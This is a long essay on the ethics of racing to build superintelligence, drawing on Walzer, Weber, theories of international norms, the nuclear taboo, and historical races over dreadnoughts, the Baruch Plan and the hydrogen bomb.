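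Glover is less sympathetic to people who want to stay out. He discusses a principle he takes from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way, but thinks they can put too high a value on keeping their own hands clean when others suffer for it. If Jim refuses, nineteen people die who could have lived. A handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* also questions the weight Williams gives to other people's agency. Its example is whether our duty to send money to famine victims depends on whether drought or government graft caused the famine.

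A lab that joins the AI race in order to make AI safer is less like George than it seems. George would do some good by working with less zeal than the other man. Glover's scientist likewise considers working as slowly as he can without losing his job. But a safety-minded AI lab has influence only if it keeps up with the leaders, so it has to work about as fast as the rivals it worries about.

Williams dismisses the idea that George's choice would set a precedent, because George is "not in a sufficiently public situation". The head of a leading AI lab is, because investors, recruits and foreign governments are all watching. A junior engineer at the same lab is more like George, and can more plausibly claim that refusing would change nothing.

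### Do statesmen have a special licence?

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that people who hold political power need a different ethic from private individuals. In his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation", he described an ethics of conviction, whose followers do what is right and leave the results to God, and an ethics of responsibility, whose followers answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. Politicians work by means of force, and if they refuse to use it, they may leave the people who depend on them at the mercy of others who will.

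Weber's responsible leader must weigh both the danger of falling behind and the danger of speeding everyone up, because a rival's reaction is a foreseeable result of racing. Considering consequences therefore doesn't by itself justify racing. The prudence that Hans Morgenthau recommends also requires weighing both dangers. Weber also thought politicians needed conviction, and he admired leaders who feel the full weight of their responsibility and still reach a point where they can go no further.

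The American political theorist Michael Walzer, in *Political Action* (1973), describes a leader who believes torture is always wrong. His police have captured a rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, and he orders them to torture the man. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a moral wrong. He calls this the problem of "dirty hands", a phrase he took from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the idea back to Machiavelli.

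Walzer's idea of dirty hands does not excuse a leader's wrongdoing. A person with a good excuse has nothing to feel guilty about, but Walzer expects the leader to feel guilty and suffer some penalty. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, quotes Walzer's remark that this guilt is evidence both that the politician is not too good for politics and that he is good enough for it. A government that took this view of AI would admit that it was wronging the people it endangered, rather than tell them that competition had left it no choice and so no responsibility.

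In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer went further and argued that leaders may break even the rule against killing innocent people in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and exceptionally horrifying. His main example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it was fighting Nazi Germany almost alone and had few other ways to hit back. He thinks this may have been justified at first. But the bombing continued until 1945, long after the emergency had passed, and most of the victims died in the later years.

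Nick and de Wijze, in their introduction to a collection of papers on dirty hands, observe that requiring a supreme emergency sets a far higher standard than Walzer's 1973 examples, which included a politician's deal with a corrupt ward boss. Only a threat to the survival of a whole community is enough. A rival's superintelligence might be such a threat, but a government would have to show that it was close and could not be prevented any other way. A government that lets its companies sell the rival advanced chips can hardly claim a supreme emergency. It would also be strange to protect a community with a project that might cause its extinction.

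### Can a chief executive claim the same licence?

Walzer's politician claims to act on behalf of the public, who in a democracy can remove him, but a company's leaders act for its owners. Most of the people the company's AI might harm did not choose its leaders and cannot dismiss them.

Walzer also lets political communities, but not individuals, invoke supreme emergency. Someone in mortal danger may fight off the attacker but may not kill a bystander to escape. Walzer admits he is not sure how to explain why communities should have more freedom than this. Whatever the explanation, it is unlikely to apply to a company, which can collapse without anyone dying. Politicians who get their hands dirty also gain power and fame by it, as Walzer knew, and a chief executive may gain a fortune as well. These rewards give outsiders good reason not to let executives judge their own case, though they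 don't prove bad faith.

An executive could reply that governments have failed to act, so somebody else has to take responsibility. Private people do have some freedom in emergencies. A passer-by may break down the door of a burning house, but we also expect them to call the fire brigade and get out of its way when it comes. Similarly, a company that believes it is facing an emergency should show its evidence to the public authorities, ask them for rules that bind everyone, and accept those rules even when they hurt its business.

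Weber's ethics of responsibility is easier to apply to executives than Walzer's permission for statesmen to do wrong. Anyone with power over other people's lives should answer for the foreseeable results of using it. An executive can have this duty without having that permission.

### Does morality stop at the border?

Some realists would say that a state needs no excuse for racing, because morality does not bind states. They usually argue from Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government. If nobody can enforce the rules, nobody can be sure that others will keep them, so nobody has a duty to keep them first.

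The American philosopher Charles Beitz criticised this argument in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), arguing that states are not in the position of Hobbes's individuals. Hobbes thought that people were roughly equal, since even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth, but states differ enormously in power. They also depend on one another economically and can reasonably expect one another to keep many of their agreements. Beitz's more basic objection was that Hobbes's argument is about the survival of people. A state's interests matter morally only because of the people they serve, and people in other states matter too.

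Superintelligence might make Hobbes's comparison of states to people living without a government more accurate, because even the strongest states could be suddenly destroyed. But Hobbes held that people in danger should seek peace whenever they had some hope of getting it, and he excused them from restraint only when it would make them easy prey. His argument does not excuse a government that refuses to find out whether its rival would accept an agreement.

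The philosopher Marshall Cohen argued in "Moral Skepticism and International Relations" (1984) that many realists attack a crude version of morality, in which rules apply whatever the circumstances. A sensible morality takes circumstances into account. It might permit a government to break a treaty if keeping it would mean the country's destruction, but not just to gain an advantage. On this view, a government that cites danger is making a moral argument, and others may ask whether the danger is real and whether it justifies what the government wants to do.

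### People in other countries

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, but they too could die if either country lost control of a superintelligence. If racing added one percentage point to the chance of human extinction, that would mean 82 million expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people, about 64 million of them outside the two countries.

Morgenthau was right that leaders have special duties to their own people, but those duties are a much stronger justification for giving their people extra help than for endangering others. A mother may feed her own child before the neighbours' children, but she may not speed past a playground to get her child to school on time.

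International law has a similar principle. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. It ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another.

Governments expose foreigners to some risks, such as those from air travel and nuclear power. These risks are mostly small, many countries impose them on each other, and the victims of an accident may get compensation. But the risk from a race to superintelligence could be large, only a few countries can impose it, and nobody would be left to compensate if humanity went extinct.

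A government might say that foreigners would also be better off if it won. *Against racing to AGI* separates this moral case for an American victory from the case based on national self-interest. The moral case is a better kind of argument because it considers everyone's interests. But a government that uses it must fully count the danger to foreigners and take their opinions seriously. If most Brazilians and Kenyans would rather both sides stopped, neither Washington nor Beijing can claim to be racing on their behalf.

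### The best case for taking part

The strongest reply participants can give is that abstaining leaves the outcome to less scrupulous people. Those who remain will decide how much testing is enough, and governments will ask them for advice. A careful lab can discover dangers, publish methods that its rivals adopt, and show legislators that a precaution is affordable. When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the others finished the bomb without him. If billions of lives depend on who builds superintelligence, wanting a clear conscience is not a good enough reason to abstain.

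This reply depends on facts, so participants need evidence that a rival would build the same thing at about the same time without them. The rival's spending, chips and internal plans would be better evidence than its speeches. Participants also need someone independent to compare their safety with their rivals', and the most informative cases are those in which a lab lost money or its place in the race by being cautious. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and later said in court filings that the Pentagon's response could reduce its revenue by billions of dollars. Its refusal is good evidence about how it wants people to use its models, but not about whether it would slow down to make them safer.

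A lab's effect on everyone else's speed is harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers could still check whether rivals raised budgets, brought releases forward or shortened testing after a lab released a new model. A lab cannot use its rivals as an excuse if it would carry on whatever they did. It could say in advance what evidence would make it stop, and let outsiders check whether that point had come.

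## How could a moral appeal restrain a competitor?

A moral appeal is a public call for restraint based on what is right rather than on a threat or a payment. Realists expect governments to ignore such appeals when power is at stake, and a rival may keep racing even without a good excuse. But an appeal also reaches voters, soldiers, scientists and other governments, some of whom can make it harder for a leader to continue the race.

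### From words to conduct

Public disapproval can discourage a leader from acting, because a leader who does something that many people consider wrong may lose votes, allies in the legislature or the staff needed to carry it out. Political scientists also write of "audience costs", the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public promise. A government that faces high audience costs can make promises that foreigners believe. But some governments have much less to fear from their own people than others. A campaign that restrained Washington but not Beijing could leave the United States pausing while China raced, which is the worst outcome for a player in a stag hunt.

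An appeal can also change what work a competitor's staff are willing to do. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point out that professional training teaches values as well as techniques. Doctors learn to put life first, while soldiers learn to sacrifice it for strategic goals. When governments cleaned up the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded them to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded people. Professional values can also work against a cause, as when World Bank economists resisted anti-poverty projects because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. AI researchers are scarce, so a firm would find their collective refusal harder to ignore than outside criticism.

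Rivals who distrust each other may still observe the same limit if it is obvious. Thomas Schelling argued that "no nuclear weapons" is a workable limit in war partly because it is so simple. If the limit allowed small bombs but not large ones, each side would have to guess how small the other meant. Moral language can help set a simple limit by making one kind of act seem different from all the others. An appeal against "dangerous AI" is too vague to do this. A ban on fully autonomous AI research comes closer, though a lab could still cross that limit gradually.

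In a stag hunt, each side also needs to believe that the other fears the outcome. Saying so is weak evidence, because a government that had already decided to race would gain by persuading its rival to pause, and might claim to fear catastrophe whether it did or not. The claim is more convincing if making it puts the speaker at a disadvantage. A leader who tells voters and generals that their own country's project might kill them, for example, will find it harder to continue the project. Scientists can also publish their reasons for worry, which the rival's experts can check without trusting the writers.

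Finally, an appeal can build support for a law, which also binds people the appeal didn't persuade. Finnemore and Sikkink note that formal rules define what counts as a violation and how governments will respond. For example, the rules on chemical and biological weapons helped governments coordinate sanctions and intrusive inspections against Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

### How a norm takes hold

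A norm is a standard of proper conduct that actors expect one another to follow. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms, though they stress that many never complete it.

| Stage | Who promotes the norm | How | Why others adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergence** | Campaigners, called "norm entrepreneurs" | Persuasion, often by renaming or dramatising an issue | They come to believe in it |
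| **Cascade** | Governments that have adopted it, international organisations, campaign networks | Praise, criticism, sanctions and rewards | They want legitimacy, acceptance and esteem |
| **Internalisation** | Professions and officials | Training, law and habit | Few people consider doing anything else |

Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, is an example of a norm entrepreneur. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigned for the treaty that became the first Geneva Convention. Armies had treated captured medical staff as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues persuaded commanders that they could protect the wounded and still win. Campaigners often succeed this way, by changing what people think their interests are.

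Moral appeals can make very slow progress at first. The American campaign for women's suffrage held its Seneca Falls convention in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, every country that adopted women's suffrage had a strong domestic movement demanding it. Afterwards, some governments adopted it without that pressure, because people had come to expect it of a modern state.

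Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of states have accepted a norm. It also matters which states accept it, because some are "critical", meaning that their refusal would defeat the norm's purpose. In May 1997 about 60 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines. Britain and France, which both produced mines, then joined them, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 adherents to the Ottawa treaty by December. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

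A norm against racing to superintelligence would hardly reduce the danger if every government except those of the United States and China accepted it. Its subject may also make it harder to spread. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that campaigns spread most easily between countries when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. A photograph can show a child who lost a leg to a land mine. An AI catastrophe would harm innocent people too, but experts still dispute how training a model would lead to one.

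The life cycle is more useful as a description than as a forecast. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or can predict when one will. Many campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the temperance movement never reached a tipping point.

### The realist reply

Mearsheimer gives rules and norms much less credit. In his 1994 article, he argues that international institutions, by which he means negotiated rules about how states should cooperate and compete, have "minimal influence on state behavior". In his view, the most powerful states write the rules to preserve or increase their own power. He accepts that NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but attributes the peace to the balance of power behind it. He similarly explains the superpowers' arms control treaties as deals that roughly reflected each side's strength and addressed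 worries about cheating.

His best evidence is the League of Nations. In the 1920s, when no great power was intent on aggression, the League settled a dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Åland Islands and pressed three countries to withdraw their troops from Albania. It then failed six serious tests between 1931, when Japan invaded Manchuria, and 1939, when the Soviet Union invaded Finland. This evidence suggests that norms can hold when following them requires little sacrifice, but don't restrain a powerful state that badly wants to break them.

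The land-mine treaty is a more recent example. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia. None of them is a great power, but they dropped the norm when it became a burden on their defence.

Some of Mearsheimer's critics reply that American leaders have clearly valued institutions. Ruggie (1995) recalls that after 1945 they pursued institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification over realists' opposition. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, object that Mearsheimer has to attribute this enthusiasm to ideological blindness, which is an awkward explanation for someone who assumes that states calculate rationally. But governments might value institutions as tools of power, so neither reply shows that a rule ever stopped a great power from taking something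 it badly wanted.

Stronger evidence against the realist view would be a case in which a great power expected to gain a lot by breaking a norm, had little fear of retaliation, and still held back. Its private records would have to show that leaders thought the act was wrong, or that they expected others to think so. A realist who called the fear of condemnation self-interest would be conceding that a shared moral judgement can change what is in a government's interest. Finnemore and Sikkink see no need to choose between norms and rational calculation, because people calculate about norms too.

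The norm account would be weakened if governments broke a rule as soon as it became burdensome and felt no need to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink treat justifications as the main evidence of a norm. When the United States explained why it still needed mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them. By this standard, the norm also survived the withdrawals of 2025, though it was too weak to prevent them, because the departing governments explained themselves and promised to go on protecting civilians.

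### Why has nobody used nuclear weapons since 1945?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot fully explain this, and that a moral taboo on their first use developed after World War II. She told *Washington Monthly* that the most important restraint today is that people think of nuclear weapons as different from conventional ones.

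Much of her evidence concerns wars in which the United States fought opponents that had no nuclear weapons. In February 1953, during the Korean War, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained to the National Security Council about moral inhibitions on using the atomic bomb. He said the Soviets had succeeded in setting the bomb apart from other weapons, and he wanted to end the distinction. This is good evidence because Dulles did not share the inhibition and would hardly have complained about a constraint that did not exist. The United States later lost about 58,000 people in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons.

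The main rival explanation, deterrence, easily accounts for restraint between Washington and Moscow, and can be stretched to cover Korea and Vietnam, where the other side had a nuclear-armed backer. It doesn't explain as well why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the 1982 Falklands War, because Argentina had none of its own and no ally likely to use them on its behalf.

But Britain did not need nuclear weapons to win, and the same may be true of most of these wars. In 1967 JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, reported that nuclear weapons would achieve little in Vietnam. The enemy moved in small groups through forest, while American bases would be excellent targets if the Soviet Union or China supplied nuclear weapons in return. Before the Gulf War of 1991, General Colin Powell had his staff study a nuclear attack on Iraqi forces. He wrote in his memoirs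 that seriously damaging one division dispersed in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. He had already told the secretary of defense that they were not going to let that genie loose, so in his case both moral aversion and military judgement weighed against using them.

The political scientist T. V. Paul calls the non-use of nuclear weapons a "tradition" rather than a taboo. He argues that leaders hold back partly because they fear for their country's reputation and do not want to set a precedent that others might follow. These motives are more self-interested than respect for a taboo, but they also depend on everyone recognizing the same limit.

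The norm against using nuclear weapons developed in the 1950s against American interests as Dulles understood them, since NATO expected to face a larger Soviet army in Europe and planned to use nuclear weapons against it. This history is hard to reconcile with the idea that norms only reflect the wishes of the strongest state, although realists can add that non-use now suits the United States, whose conventional forces are the strongest in the world.

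The record of non-use therefore partly supports Tannenwald but does not refute the realists. Leaders felt constrained by the norm, but there is no clear case in which it alone stopped them from doing something they expected to be very useful. Guided low-yield nuclear weapons may provide a better test, because they could destroy some targets that conventional weapons cannot, with fewer civilian deaths than older bombs. Non-use should weaken as these weapons improve if it rests mainly on nuclear weapons' lack of military usefulness, but it should last if people object to the whole category.

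Even a strong taboo on using nuclear weapons did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads. Hunter Ash argues that building AGI is the same act as firing it. If he is right, AI requires a norm against building, for which the nuclear precedent is much less encouraging than it is for a norm against use.

### Would the public object?

Survey experiments suggest that public opinion would be a weak barrier to nuclear use. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave several hundred Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory developing a nuclear bomb in Syria. The president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles' chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use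 seemed to worry mostly that other states might follow the precedent and attack the United States or its allies.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave a representative sample of Americans a harder choice in July 2015. In their scenario, the United States imposed sanctions after catching Iran violating a nuclear agreement. Iran then attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the same as the death toll at Pearl Harbor (*Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, The National Interest). The president could either continue a ground war that might kill 20,000 American soldiers or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

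According to The Harvard Crimson's (2017) report of a talk by Sagan, 60 per cent of survey respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost as many approved when the death toll was two million. Support fell to just over 40 per cent when the scenario also offered a diplomatic settlement. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve (Stanford News, 2017).

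Some respondents evidently said they would support the president in a choice that they would not have made themselves. War on the Rocks notes that respondents preferred an air strike that killed 100,000 civilians to the ground war, whether the bombs were nuclear or conventional, but preferred the ground war to a strike that killed two million. For a leader worried about the domestic reaction to a strike, approval is more relevant than preference.

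Later experiments have found much the same willingness. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as expected American military deaths rose. Support for using them was especially high among people with strongly punitive attitudes.

Foreign opinion may not be much of a barrier either. An article in Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India in which people supported nuclear strikes by an allied or partner country no less than strikes by their own. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use. None of the imaginary targets could hit back with nuclear weapons, so support might be lower against an opponent that could. By contrast, Schwartz (2024) quotes a prediction in NSC-68, an American policy paper of 1950, that more people abroad than at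 home would doubt that a nuclear war against the Soviet Union was just.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the earlier experiments used fictitious stories without real political stakes. They based their own on statements that Donald Trump made about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. Other surveys have found that many people in Western democracies want to abolish nuclear weapons, which suggests that answers depend heavily on the question. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence for weak public norms impressive but contested, and criticises the theory behind it.

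The surveys also do not measure what leaders think. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011) observes that almost nobody in either party in Washington was talking seriously about a preventive nuclear attack on Iran, although some policymakers had favoured preventive nuclear war fifty years earlier. A taboo could be strong among officials and officers but weak among voters. Non-use would then depend on what a small group considers acceptable, and a president who did not share the taboo could expect most voters to support a strike. The same might be true of AI if voters were told that a dangerous project would save their own soldiers' lives.

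### Moral language in the service of power

E. H. Carr's suspicion of powers that preach peace also applies to norm campaigns, since campaigners may call for restraint that would burden others more than themselves. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain called for the abolition of submarines, whose attacks on merchant ships it considered inhumane. Britain also had the most merchant ships to lose. France, which had a weaker surface fleet, refused.

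The Soviet Union made a similar moral appeal against the atomic bomb. In 1950 the Soviet-backed World Peace Council launched the Stockholm Appeal for an absolute ban on nuclear weapons, when the United States had far more of them. Dulles was right that this campaign served Soviet interests. But it may also have helped create a norm that later restrained the Soviet Union, so even a self-serving appeal may do some good.

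Pomozova and Litvak (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, compare official documents from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia, and find nearly identical commitments to safety, human rights and transparency. In their view, the shared wording hides different goals. They read a Chinese position paper from November 2022, which calls for AI that benefits all mankind, as a bid for leadership in AI ethics. They say Western governments prefer to describe the competition as a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism. They expect the leading countries to set ethical standards that suit themselves and to avoid voluntary limits.

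Their article is also an example of the competition over ethical language that it describes. Both authors work at universities in Moscow, and they want Russia to gain influence by offering its own AI ethics to countries with similar values. They treat Western concern with inclusivity as ideology and suggest that Russia could be more objective. Yet they also quote the Russian AI strategy's statement that ethical norms "should not hinder the pace of development". Comparing official documents can show that governments compete over ethical language, but it can't show that the language never affects what they do.

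Finnemore and Sikkink quote Carr's view that "political action must be based on a coordination of morality and power", though they fault him for offering only anecdotes about how ordinary people judge such matters. Listeners can test an appeal by asking whether it would bind the speaker too. A country that calls for a pause in AI should be willing to accept inspections if it is ahead, and to keep the same rule after it catches up if it is behind.

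A government that uses moral language for advantage also gives its critics something to quote. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how campaigners embarrass leaders by pointing out the gap between their words and actions, and suggest that states unsure of their international standing adopt new norms most eagerly. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, mainly to win recognition of Europe's post-war borders, but the text also contained promises on human rights. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague began to publicise violations of these promises, and the authorities jailed many of them. Historians still disagree about how much the dissidents' campaign contributed to the end of Communist rule in Eastern Europe.

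## Which technology races ran on despite calls for restraint?

Between 1906 and 1972, governments considered limits on battleships, atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and missiles with several warheads, but built all four. Well-placed people warned of the danger early in each race, so ignorance does not explain why the races continued.

### Battleships, 1906–1912

Britain completed HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. It made older battleships obsolete, and because Britain had more of those than anyone else, Germany could now compete from a nearly equal start in the most important class of warship. Germany had been building a fleet since 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. He wanted it to be strong enough that Britain would rather make concessions than risk fighting it, though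 he did not expect to outbuild Britain.

Britain's new Liberal government wanted to save money, so the prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, cut the warship-building programme. In March 1907 he published an article asking the great powers to limit their armaments. He claimed that other countries accepted British naval supremacy because it threatened nobody, but many Germans did feel threatened. That January, a rumour that the British admiral Sir John Fisher was about to attack had caused panic in the port of Kiel, and Fisher had in fact suggested such an attack to the king. Germany refused to discuss limits at the Hague peace conference that summer, and in 1908 it raised its building rate to four large warships a year.

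In 1909 the British Admiralty learned that German shipyards were collecting guns and armour ahead of schedule, and feared that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Ministers argued over whether to build four ships or six, the opposition and the newspapers demanded eight, and the government ordered eight. Germany turned out to have far fewer than 17. The Admiralty had overestimated its rival, much as the United States later did with the missile gap.

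The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, offered to slow warship construction if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused because neutrality might leave France to face Germany without British help. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a compromise. The Germans were about to pass another navy law, which would add three battleships and keep more crews ready for war. They offered to delay the extra ships but not to drop the law. Britain would promise only not to attack unprovoked. Neither side moved much further, and Germany published the law in March.

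Winston Churchill, who then ran the Admiralty, made a simpler offer that month. If Germany cancelled the three large ships it was due to start in 1913, Britain would cancel the five it would otherwise build. Anybody could have checked that both sides complied, since a battleship took more than two years to build in a yard full of workers. The offer also required no promises about a future war. But it would have preserved Britain's lead, which Tirpitz had spent 14 years trying to reduce, and the Kaiser turned it down.

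German naval spending roughly doubled between 1905 and 1913. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had about 29 modern capital ships to Germany's 17, and Berlin had begun to put its army first. The race had slowed because Germany was losing it. Germany never got the concessions Tirpitz had promised, and its battle fleet spent most of the war in port.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. No country would be allowed such a plant of its own, so inspectors who found one would know its owner was cheating without having to work out what the plant was for. The physicists Robert Oppenheimer and Isidor Rabi had supplied the main ideas.

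According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the committee left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought an agreement without penalties was worthless. In his speech of 14 June, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

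Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Moscow insisted on keeping its veto. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories.

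The Americans also thought they had time. Most atomic scientists estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, which was almost exactly right, but many officials considered the country too backward to do it that quickly. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945.

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables that show how Stalin handled the talks. In October 1946 one of Moscow's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any inspection. In November Stalin agreed to propose permanent international control, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway thinks that Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their atomic monopoly, and that his attention to the wording does not mean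 he thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

Baruch made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse his plan. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that he gave Gromyko three days to agree and treated any suggested change as sacrilege. The magazine also pointed out a flaw in the plan's penalties, since a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it had no chance in the Security Council.

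Researchers still disagree about the main cause of the failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several accounts. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and his co-authors think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Gromyko himself said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. This is hindsight, but it fits the date of the Soviet crash programme. A more tactful American offer would probably have failed as well, though the United States would have lost little by trying one.

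In November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test, a group of American scientists at Brookhaven urged Washington in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) to stop presenting its proposals as take it or leave it. By then, the race those proposals were meant to prevent had begun. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings Institution study, estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 prices.

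### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

Atomic bombs split heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and can be made almost as powerful as its builder likes. After the Soviet atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller and his allies called for a crash programme to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to pursue such a programme.

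In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of building the Super within five years at better than even. All eight members present nevertheless opposed an all-out effort. Six of them wrote that the weapon might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever build it. They hoped the United States could set an example by refusing and put some limit on the totality of war. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say publicly that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other countries to join a pledge against it.

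The scientists did not object to nuclear weapons as such. The same report recommends studying how to produce more fissionable material and intensifying work on atomic bombs for the battlefield. They also argued on practical grounds that if the Soviet Union built the Super anyway, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that other countries could probably detect a test, so a pledge would have some value even without inspectors.

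Supporters of the Super thought that the Soviet Union was bound to get it, and that a country that chose to do without it would become a second-class power or worse. Several of them saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. Lilienthal, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and most of his fellow commissioners opposed a crash programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for a few minutes. By one official's account, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

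Truman never made the public appeal that Fermi and Rabi had asked for. After the announcement, Senator Brien McMahon, who had supported the hydrogen bomb, did plead for what the Federation of American Scientists called a "spectacular" new attempt at peace. In 1952 a State Department panel under Oppenheimer recommended postponing the first test. The test went ahead that November, with an explosion about a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs.

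### Would it have been safe to wait?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would probably have happened if Truman had accepted the General Advisory Committee's advice not to develop the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had built one anyway. He published his analysis in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, after the government declassified the committee's report in 1974. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. York assumes that this test would have alarmed the Americans into a crash programme, helped by better computers and three more years of research.

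| | What happened | York's most probable case | York's worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First American superbomb test** | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| **First Soviet superbomb test** | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Soviet Union would have led by about five months. York argues that this would not have upset the balance, because a country needs years to turn a prototype into a large number of weapons, and the United States had more factories. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, at least as powerful as the bomb the Soviets tested in 1953. More probably, the Soviets would have taken longer, because they would not have had an American test to show them that a much bigger bomb was possible. York gives an agreement to stop "much less than an even chance", but thinks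 the possible benefit justified a small risk.

His suggestion that fallout from the 1952 test may have given Soviet scientists clues to the design now looks weaker than the rest of his reasoning. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that his colleagues collected fresh snow to look for traces of the test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. Knowing that the Americans had succeeded would still have encouraged the Soviet scientists.

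York's argument has held up better on the size of the Soviet bomb of 1953. Many people took the test as proof that Moscow was ten months behind. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel led by Hans Bethe analysed the debris and found that fusion had supplied at most a fifth of the bomb's energy. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) therefore puts the gap between comparable tests at three years. But that gap resulted partly from Truman's decision, so it is not enough to prove that the United States could have waited.

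Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, thought Oppenheimer's colleagues were wrong about Stalin. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity, and would have hurried to take advantage of it either way. He was a junior scientist in 1949 and had no access to Stalin's thinking, but other evidence supports his view. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* dates the start of work on the bomb by Sakharov's group to June 1948, more than a year before the American debate. Goncharov, who also worked on Soviet weapons, traces the idea to a memo of September 1945 and says espionage helped the early research.

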